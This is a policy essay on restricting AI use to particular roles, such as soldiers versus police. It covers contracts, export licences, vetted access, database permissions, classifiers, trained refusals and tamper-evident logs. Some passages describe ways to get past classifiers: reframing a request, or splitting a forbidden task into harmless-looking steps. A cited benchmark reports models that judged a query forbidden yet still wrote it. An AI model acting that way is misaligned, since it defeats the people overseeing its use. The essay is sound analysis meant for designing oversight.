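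The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story on Hiru News, mentions a report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the others took them, so Google's contract might contain the same police clause as OpenAI's, a stricter one, or none.

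In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, including any changes proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether the terms differed, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's language had changed between 28 February and 1 May. Her question about whether the agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance" bears directly on the convoy example.

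The differences matter because, if only seven of the eight suppliers banned police work, the sergeant could use the eighth. A developer whose model runs entirely on the Pentagon's computers would also have no safety stack of its own to stop the request.

### The clause for civilian agencies

A similar argument arose over civilian contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, whose civilian agencies include the FBI and ICE. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would give the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

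The draft went further than the passages OpenAI published, because it would have settled the conflict over the safety stack in the government's favour. It did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a refusal learned in training could apparently have stayed, but a filter that OpenAI or Anthropic ran outside the model would have had to let the request through.

Suppliers objected, and GSA published a new draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The June licence covered only the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract or order.

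GSA released the final clause in late September, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports no change to the narrower licence. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that it can use before it makes a formal rule. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

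Where the final clause applies, it overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier's ban on police work would therefore apply only if it did not conflict with the clause or the order. The government may suspend a model at any time. Within seven days, the supplier must report any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or degrades its performance. An agency might argue that a new refusal to link names and vehicles degrades performance.

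The final clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of EFF worries that officials could use this vague phrase to reject suppliers whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final text much less open to political abuse than earlier drafts, but thinks an official could still try to coerce a supplier.

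Even so, a licence tied to the scope of work is a promising form of role restriction. If ICE ordered a model for translating documents, the licence would not cover using it to make a chart of protesters, even if the chart were lawful. The supplier could object without writing a policy on policing. But ICE would write the order, and could describe the work as broadly as "analysis in support of the agency's mission".

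## Could licences tied to the user or the end use work?

In export licensing, one government decides what another country's army or police may receive, so the user does not set its own terms. Governments have licensed exports for decades, and their record gives some idea of what a similar licence for AI could achieve.

### Export rules that depend on the customer

Export controls usually start from a list of sensitive products. End-user and end-use controls also depend on who will receive a product and what they will do with it, so they can stop the sale of something as ordinary as a laptop.

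The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses American exports of dual-use goods and software. Its rule *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers seven countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. An exporter who knows that a customer is a "military end user" from one of these countries needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The rule applies to everything under BIS's control for Russia and Belarus, and to a list of items for the other five countries.

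This is a role restriction, but it does not separate soldiers from police, because the definition of a military end user includes the national police and the national guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a stricter rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which targets military intelligence agencies such as Russia's GRU and covers every item that BIS controls.

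In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a separate category for "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". The category included prisons, as well as private data centres that do such work for a government. It left out firefighters and ambulance crews, and police who belong to the military would have stayed in the military category. This definition could be useful for AI because it depends on what a body may do to people, not what it is called. The bureau does not seem to have adopted the proposal, which is missing from its list of rule changes up to September 2025.

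The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 depends more on the end use. Exporters to a country under an arms embargo may need a licence even for unlisted goods that will go into weapons or help to make them. Another rule covers unlisted products that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations, but only if they are "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Developers build general-purpose models for many other purposes, so the rule would probably not cover a frontier model even if a police force planned to read a million private messages with it.

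### Certificates and inspections

Buyers often have to sign an end-use certificate, which states who will use the product and for what. The American rules also apply when a buyer sends the product on to a third country or passes it to someone else in its own country. A Chinese company that bought a listed item for its own factory would need a new licence to give it to the army.

Officials check some of these promises by visiting the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 54 visits before licensing and 1,786 after shipment in fiscal year 2025. The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises its latest results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia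 and Belarus, has the most detailed figures.

| Checks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, all dual-use exports, fiscal 2025 | 1,840 | No failure rate in the annual report |
| BIS, related to Russia or Belarus, fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 676 | 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable, 94 unverified |
| State Department, weapons exports, fiscal 2025 | More than 350 closed | 27% unfavourable |

"Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for instance because nobody could find the company. In the State Department's programme, the most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate. Both departments pick shipments that look risky, so these rates do not show how often exports in general are diverted.

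BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. Its staff searched by hand for suspicious shipments in spreadsheets with millions of rows. They also failed to follow up on some bad results. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the bureau's watch list, and in one case the entry took almost two years.

Exporters still have reason to be careful, because BIS can punish them even when it cannot reach the foreign buyer. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million of that for supplying chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted Chinese organisations.

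### Jeeps in Guatemala City

An inspection can confirm where a machine is without showing how its owner uses it. The United States gave Guatemala jeeps for task forces that fought drug trafficking near the borders. Police documents obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed a pattern of other uses in the months before the jeeps appeared in Guatemala City on 31 August 2018. The Pentagon concluded that Guatemalan officials had deployed them on one occasion to intimidate US embassy staff.

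The jeeps the Pentagon gave Guatemala came with a named user, purpose and place, much like a role licence. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Northern Triangle* (2022) found that the Pentagon's monitoring programme checks only whether the recipient still has the equipment and keeps it secure. Officials told GAO that they had no authority to take the jeeps back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Guatemala used Defense Department-provided jeeps to intimidate US Embassy, GAO finds*. The Pentagon agreed to evaluate the programme but was still arranging the study in December 2025.

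Enforcement was no firmer elsewhere. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken the terms of American arms transfers. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO looked closely at 12 incidents and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved during the investigations.

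In one of the 12, a foreign government was suspected of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that the government had broken no rule, because the agreement had never clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. If an agreement sets no limits, American law lets the recipient use weapons for "internal security" as well as self-defence, so the law does not prevent their use in police work.

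### Hosted models and downloaded weights

AI changes what a licensor can see and take back, but the effect depends on how the customer gets the model.

| How the customer gets the model | Can the developer see how the customer uses it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's servers | Usually | Yes, at once |
| As a copy inside a government's closed network | Little or nothing | Only if the government cooperates |
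| As downloaded open weights | No | No |

Licensing suits a hosted model better than a jeep because the developer supplies the model anew with each request and can cut off access the day the licence ends. Anthropic's models inside Pentagon systems were in the middle row of the table, where the developer depends on its customer much as the Pentagon depended on Guatemala.

Downloaded weights are harder to control than machines. A police force could copy the file to a second server before an inspection, and an inspector who found the copy would not know what anyone had asked the model. Hickey draws on arms control research suggesting that a technology is hardest to monitor when soldiers and civilians both use it widely and it looks the same in either setting. Open-weight models closely match both conditions.

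American export law generally does not apply to software that anyone can freely download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that controls on weights would achieve much even for closed models, because outsiders can send a model many questions and train a copy on its answers. Such copies are usually weaker than the original, so the controls could still delay outsiders from matching it. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military AI may have to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. That would make roles much easier to tell apart, since an army's model would have no reason to be on a police computer. But the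 army would have to give up the commercial models it now relies on, and it could still choose to share its own model with the police.

### Licences for open-weight models

Developers can still attach conditions to the weights they release. Meta's Llama licence lets the company withdraw permission from anyone who breaks its ban on military use and require them to delete the model.

Chinese researchers built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model and described it in a paper in June 2024. Some of them worked at institutes under the army's main research academy. After Reuters reported on the tool, Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could not make the researchers delete anything. Meta's ban on such use did not help to expose the work either, since it became known through the researchers' own paper. Reuters also described a second Chinese paper,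 on using Llama to help police analyse data and make decisions.

Meta argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Llama for China's military progress, but in making it Meta conceded that the ban did not stop an army from getting the model.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are meant to bind even people who get a model second-hand. They list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to include the same list in their own terms. They became well known in 2022 through the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids using it to produce information for law enforcement or immigration processes, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime. It has no similar ban on military use, so on paper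 it restricts police more than soldiers.

These licences use a method that has worked for ordinary open-source software. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process, not a person, produces them. Without copyright, a licensor has only a contract, which a later user may never have accepted.

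No court is known to have enforced the behavioural limits in a RAIL licence. Enforcing them against a government would be especially hard. Someone who sues the US government for copyright infringement can win money but not an order to stop, so an immigration agency that ignored the ban could keep using the model. A lawsuit in California would be even less of a threat to a Chinese army laboratory.

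Agencies can also choose a model without such terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek banned military use in its early model licence, then in 2025 released its leading models under the MIT licence, which does not limit use.

### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government began to control who could use some of the most advanced American models. An executive order of 2 June directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Officials would use classified tests of hacking abilities to decide which models the framework would cover. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking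 Government Review of AI Models*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026). It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

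On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of review becoming "the long-term default". The government approved a wide release on 8 July.

Commentators with very different politics concluded that this amounted to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that the government justified the controls with only verbal evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system with no basis in statute.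 That may be true of the June order, but the government got what it wanted through export law in one case and a request in the other.

These measures restricted access by nationality and trust, not by whether the user was a soldier or a police officer, but they show a problem that role licences could also face. The government barred a category of user that Anthropic could not readily identify, so Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* accordingly advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Police forces and army units are easier to identify because they usually buy through official contracts, but contractors who work for several agencies would need a separate account for each.

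### What a domestic role licence would contain

A domestic role licence could apply to the agency that uses AI, whichever model it runs. An export licence binds the seller because the foreign buyer is out of reach, but a government can reach its own agencies. Downloading an open-weight model would then not get an agency around the rule, though it would make a breach harder to detect. The licence would need to set out:

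- the unit that holds it and the legal capacity in which the unit acts, for example a Guard intelligence section in Title 32 status
- the functions it permits, such as summarising foreign media or planning flood relief, with everything else forbidden until the licensing authority adds it
- the data that users may give the model
- who may receive the results, so that a unit would need permission to pass a list of names to the police, as an exporter needs permission for a resale
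- a log of requests, with a copy that the licensing authority holds and can inspect without notice
- an expiry date, and the authority's power to suspend the licence sooner.

If the president took the Guard section into federal service, its legal capacity would change and the licence would lapse. The section would then need a new licence, which could permit less police work, or more if the president had validly invoked the Insurrection Act.

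The list of permitted functions would be the hardest part to write. "Intelligence support" would permit almost anything, while a very narrow list would mean analysts often needed amendments. The proposal for foreign-security end users suggests a workable test, which is whether the result will help somebody arrest, detain, monitor or search a person. Translating a weather report would pass, but ranking suspects would need specific permission.

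Delay is a drawback of licensing. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, but an authority could give most of them the same standard licence for tasks such as drafting reports and transcribing interviews, and examine only unusual requests one by one. In a kidnapping, it could let the police act at once and review the decision within days.

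### Can a state license itself?

The main objection to a domestic licence is that the state would be licensing itself. An official who worked for the president would decide what the president's soldiers and agents could do, and would face the most pressure when a refusal mattered most. Export law is already lenient towards the government that runs it, since the only licence exception in the two American end-user rules is for the US government's own agencies and staff. The secrecy of the 2026 framework adds to the worry. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who calls one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and denies the other party the same access.

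The objection is strong against a licensing office inside the executive branch, but states do let independent bodies regulate their own agencies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and has fined it for breaking the rules. President Trump's dismissal of one of the commissioners in June 2025 showed that this independence has limits.

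Britain has an example much closer to AI surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for an intelligence agency to intercept someone's messages normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner approves it. Commissioners are current or former senior judges. The prime minister appoints them on the recommendation of the heads of the judiciary, among others, and can usually remove one early only if both Houses of Parliament agree. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect at once, but it ends if a commissioner does not approve it within three working days.

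The same act requires intelligence agencies to get a warrant before they keep and search large sets of personal data, most of it about people of no interest to them. The warrant states why staff may look at the data, and police forces cannot apply for one. It is in effect a role licence, and a similar law could cover the models that agencies use to search such data.

Commissioners refuse very few applications. Ministers may be sending them only strong cases, but the commissioners' task is also limited, since they review the minister's reasoning roughly as a court reviews a government decision, rather than deciding the case afresh. They also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, admitted to the chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had stored intercepted data on a system that did not reliably follow the rules on copying and deletion. Senior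 MI5 staff had known of serious gaps for about a year. Fulford then demanded more proof before the commissioners approved warrants for data on that system, which an official who answered to the home secretary might not have dared to do. But he could act only after MI5 had told him, and an authority that licensed AI would be in the same position if its logs came only from the agencies it was meant to control.

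## Could technical controls enforce a role?

A licensing authority could do more if it got some of its evidence from the AI system rather than from the licensed agency. Software between the user and the model could record who asked for what and block requests that break the licence. How well this works depends on what the software can observe. Applying a role restriction requires establishing the user's identity, the legal capacity in which they are acting and, often, the purpose of the request.

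The words of a request are poor evidence of who sent it or why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?", which a vaccine researcher or someone planning a biological attack could ask. A safety system that reads only the text will sometimes refuse the researcher or help the attacker.

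Wybitul therefore proposes checking the user as well as the text. A developer would sort sensitive answers into categories and decide what check, if any, each category needs. Basic biology would need none, gene-editing protocols would need proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins would need a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul did not run an experiment, but estimates that even requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Existing classifiers already refuse about 0.5% of queries by mistake.

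The burden would be heavier in police and intelligence work because detectives and analysts ask about named people all day, whereas few members of the public ask a chatbot about pathogens.

### The same officer and the same question

A soldier's authority to help the police, unlike a biosafety certificate, can lapse when the president signs an order. Suppose a National Guard sergeant asks a model for a chart linking 40 names to number-plate records and public posts. On Tuesday the sergeant is in Title 32 status, under the governor's command, and state law allows the unit to make the chart for the city police. If the president takes the unit into federal service on Wednesday without invoking the Insurrection Act, the Pentagon's ban on surveillance for the police then applies to the sergeant.

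The sergeant's name, password, laptop, network and wording of the request are the same on both days. Only the unit's orders have changed, and the software has no access to those unless somebody connects it to them.

Police face a simpler version of this problem with warrants. A detective may search a suspect's location records on the last day of a warrant but not the day after. Software can handle this fairly easily because a warrant has a number and an expiry date. If the court entered both into the system, the detective's access would end automatically when the warrant expired.

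The armed forces could similarly tie permissions to orders. Their personnel system could send each soldier's duty status to the AI platform, which would load the permissions for that status. This would probably work for a planned deployment, but it would work badly when the status was in dispute, as it was in Los Angeles in June 2025. The database would record only one status for each soldier, and the government that gave the disputed order would enter it.

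Even a perfect personnel record would not show whether an FBI agent on an espionage case is doing intelligence work or police work, because no order marks the change from one to the other. The agent's legal capacity depends on the purpose of the work, and the software has to rely on what the agent types to determine that purpose.

### Verified accounts and vetted access

Identity is the easiest of the three to establish. AI companies already change what a model will do depending on who is asking, and their cybersecurity programmes are the closest working precedent for a role licence. A security team often has to write attack code to test whether a fix works, and a criminal could use the same code to break in.

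OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts at three levels of access. When a user asks for working attack code for a published flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses, but the version for vetted defenders writes it. When the user then asks to try the code on a live server, the defenders' version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger checks, complies.

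OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps for a company that wants to join:

- An outside firm verifies the business, and OpenAI decides which tier the business may use.
- The approval names the users, the projects and the models it covers.
- The reduced refusals start switched off, and the customer's administrator turns them on for particular groups or projects.
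- Staff may use them only for the company's own security work, not to serve its clients.

The higher tier, Daybreak Red, also requires single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system. By default, programs that call the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, must connect from approved network addresses. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* adds that customers sign legal attestations, and that individual members have needed hardware security keys since September 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers.

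OpenAI has similar programmes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to selected institutions, also takes their biosafety and security controls into account. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes offering advanced tools to government partners as well as vetted developers.

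Much of this could also work for soldiers and police. A Guard intelligence section could have its own project, with its own credentials and a list of approved members. The rule against serving outside clients resembles a rule against passing lists of names to the police. Changes to project settings on OpenAI's platform take effect within about 15 minutes, so a platform could adjust a unit's access almost as soon as headquarters reported a change in its duty status. Even ordinary business accounts have some of these controls, since administrators on OpenAI's platform can create custom roles and limit them to one project.

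The harder part is checking that the work is authorised. In cybersecurity, the owner of a computer system can authorise a test, and a company can often prove that it owns a website. A soldier's authority to help the police comes from statutes, orders and sometimes a court ruling, which no identity-checking firm can verify. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies limit their own staff's access to the most advanced models according to need and possibly security clearance. That makes sense for protecting secrets, but clearance would not show that a soldier's work is authorised, because it stays the same when the soldier moves from military work to helping the police.

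These programmes also depend on the developer seeing some of what its customers do. According to the website Botcrawl, OpenAI said it might limit access to its more permissive models where it had little view of the user, the environment or the purpose. Developers often have little view of these on classified networks, where much military and intelligence work takes place, so vetted access run by the developer is likely to be weakest there.

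### Separate systems and restricted data

Giving each agency its own deployment reduces the need to trust what users say about themselves. If the army's model runs only on the army's network, a request almost certainly comes from someone the army has given access. A city detective could not log in, even with a convincing reason for needing the model.

Giving each agency a separate deployment shows which agency is using the system but not for what task. A sergeant would use the army's system for both military and domestic security work. In a joint task force, soldiers and police may also share a room, where a detective can read an answer on a sergeant's screen. Separation works best for agencies with one function and worst for those with two, such as the FBI or the French gendarmerie, whose members would need two systems and an incentive to use the right one.

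Limits on databases and tools are more precise. A model cannot compile a list of protesters' cars from plate records it cannot access. An agency could connect its foreign-media model only to foreign media, and require a case number and a supervisor's approval before the model could query data about people at home. Default settings also matter, as the FBI found when it stopped automatically including foreign intelligence data in searches.

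It matters a great deal whether the database or the model enforces these limits. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) tested models that turn plain-language questions into database queries. They gave the users job roles and created 21,502 test cases across 53 databases. In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. The analyst is allowed to see the sales table but not the staff table, so the obvious query breaks the rules.

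Putting the rules in the model's instructions did not reliably prevent forbidden queries. Some models reasoned correctly that the user lacked permission but still wrote the forbidden query. Extra training on examples helped only a little. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should keep enforcing permissions itself. The database compares the tables and columns in a query with a fixed list, so the same query from the same role always gets the same decision.

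Two models, with one checking the other's work, enforce roles better than a single model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs using four roles with progressively less access. In one design, a single model decided whether to answer and wrote the query. In another, one model wrote the query and a second judged whether the user's role allowed it. The scores below combine the share of forbidden requests that the system refused with the share of its refusals that were correct. A perfect system would score 1. The scores are for models given no worked examples, on the more realistic of two sets of databases.

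| Model | One model does both jobs | A second step checks the query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Even with the second step, GPT-4o-mini let through about 5% of the forbidden requests, and more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. The models tested were small or old, and current ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues found that every system became less reliable as the policy grew longer and more complex. The rules for a Guard unit are much longer than a list of database columns, and they are spread across federal statutes, state law and Pentagon instructions.

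Database permissions also have gaps. Fei and Yang point out that a user who may not see salaries can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked. Similarly, an analyst who may not search for a name could ask which car parks outside a certain house every night. Users can also bring their own data. In the example, the detective hands the sergeant a file, and limits on the army's databases would not stop the sergeant from pasting it into the model. The platform would have to restrict uploads as well, which would inconvenience users with harmless files.

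### How many flags would be right?

A classifier is a program that reads requests or answers and flags those that seem to break a rule. It can catch what the database check misses, such as a pasted list of protesters. The difficulty is that forbidden requests are probably rare.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, 0.1% of which are prohibited. A classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but such error rates would be respectable for a real classifier.

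| | Prohibited | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. Allowed requests outnumber prohibited ones so heavily that a small false alarm rate produces most of the flags. Halving that rate to 0.5% would raise the share of correct flags to only 16%.

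If the system blocked every flagged request automatically, it would stop more than ten lawful requests for each unlawful one. If people reviewed the flags instead, at five minutes each, the 10,940 flags from a million requests would take about 912 hours. A platform as large as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil could receive a million requests in a single day. With that much traffic, the network would need about 150 reviewers, each spending six hours a day on flags. Each reviewer would see around 72 flags a day, only about six of them for unlawful requests, and might well get into the habit of clicking "allow".

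On a classified network, these reviewers would need clearances, access to the particular programme and a secure place to work. Five minutes may also be too short, because a reviewer would often have to find out the unit's orders. Few of a developer's staff could do this job. The agency has more people who could, but they may answer to the same commanders as the users they are checking.

Knowing which unit each account belongs to would make flags more accurate. Suppose all the prohibited requests come from units that work with domestic police, and those units send a tenth of the traffic. A classifier applied only to their requests would produce 950 correct flags and 990 false ones, few enough for 27 reviewers to handle. The agency could also review a random tenth of the flags. That would miss most violations but might still deter people who did not know which requests would be checked.

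This arithmetic understates how easily users can deliberately avoid the classifier. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions, with different introductions. All three refused one and carried out the other. A user can also split a forbidden task into small requests that look harmless separately. The sergeant could first ask which cars travelled together, then who owns them, and later what the owners have posted.

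Linder and colleagues propose ignoring the user's stated purpose and judging a request by its technical content, weighing the help it would give an attacker against its value to defenders. This is a sensible way to enforce a use restriction, but it cannot enforce a role restriction, because the content is the same whoever sends it. Wybitul proposes verifying the user, which addresses identity, but a verified user can still lie about the purpose.

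### Models that refuse

A developer can also train the model to refuse certain tasks. This training stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network that the developer cannot see. However, the model will also refuse some lawful orders. Whether it should refuse a soldier's orders at all is a separate question.

How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might ask, then put them to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% outright. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused about a third and returned a blank for another 13%, probably because of a filter outside the model.

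These figures do not show how often models refuse soldiers in ordinary work. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the military, asked the veterans for questions that a model might treat as unsafe. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military rules and doctrine, found far fewer refusals. Of the 20 models tested, the one that refused most often refused nine questions, or 1.7%. But the refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. A soldier who asks what the rules of engagement allow is trying to follow them, so a refusal there could make a violation more likely.

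Trained refusals are also hard to adjust for each user. OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the model still refuses some requests, such as probing live business systems for weaknesses. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, reports that in OpenAI's own test on advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% without the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For requests of this kind, nearly all the restraint came from training, so OpenAI had to build a second model for its most trusted users.

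A more flexible approach is to train one model to respond to signals about the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training that model to stay within the scope researchers set. A military unit's model could receive a scope in the same way, for example "foreign media only, no identification of people in the United States", and a new one when the unit's status changed. But the model would have no means of checking the scope, which the Pentagon would write on its own networks.

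None of this holds for an open-weight model that an agency runs by itself, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Refusals leave the underlying ability in the model, where a clever prompt may still reach it. A more thorough method is to confine sensitive knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can disconnect. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to do this.

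Researchers added small extra blocks to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, which stood in for private code. Training on a virology text always changed the virology block but changed the shared part of the model only about half the time, so specialised knowledge collected mostly in its own block. A developer could later leave the virology block on for an approved laboratory and turn it off for everyone else.

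The standard alternative is to train a separate model for each group of users, leaving out the texts that group should not benefit from, so five versions require five training runs. Roland and colleagues got similar results from one run, using a model with blocks that can be switched on or off. Any combination of blocks can be on, so four blocks give 16 possible versions. With blocks switched off, their model also resisted attempts to retrain the missing knowledge much better than a model that had learned the material and then been trained to forget it.

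The method had its clearest advantage when half the training texts carried no subject label, which is closer to real life. With the relevant block switched off, the model scored as well on texts about the forbidden subject as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. A model trained without the labelled texts on that subject matched an ordinary model at 85%, because it had still learned from the unlabelled ones. At this model size, much of the score probably reflects a general grasp of language rather than knowledge of the subject.

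The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

The most important limitation here is that the method cannot separate uses that rely on the same ability. A police force has little need for detailed nuclear physics, so its version could do without that block. But the Marines' digest of foreign news and a police digest of protest plans both rely on the ability to read and summarise, so no block could contain one without the other. The method also detects nothing about the user, so an account system has to decide which blocks to turn on.

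### Logs that reveal tampering

All the controls so far try to stop a forbidden request before the model answers it. Logs help investigators find forbidden requests afterwards, provided that nobody has altered the logs. A common way to protect a log is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters and produces a completely different string if even one letter changes. Each log entry includes the string computed from the entry before it, so if anyone edits or deletes an old entry, the strings in all later entries no longer match those recomputed from the log.

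An agency that controlled the whole log could recompute the chain and hide the change. To prevent this, an outside body has to receive the latest string at regular intervals. The string does not reveal what anyone asked, so it could leave a classified network even though the log could not. The outside body would still need cleared inspectors to read the entries.

A chain of this kind proves that an entry is unchanged, not that it was true when the user made it. In Illinois a federal agent searched plate records with a local detective's password, and a tamper-evident log would still have shown the search under the detective's name. Such a log also misses requests that the system never recorded, such as those the FBI made with its filtering tool. Inspectors could catch some of these by comparing the number of log entries with a separate count of requests kept by the servers that run the model.

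A log has an advantage over real-time controls for checking legal capacity, because an inspector can compare the time of the sergeant's request with when the president's order took effect. If the order was disputed, a court may have ruled on it by then. The inspector can also see what followed, such as whether soldiers stopped the cars on the chart, which is better evidence of purpose than anything the sergeant typed. However, the review comes too late to prevent any such stops.

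### What each control detects

| Control | Identity | Legal capacity | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Yes | Only if linked to current orders or warrants | Only what the user declares | Users can share passwords or misstate their purpose |
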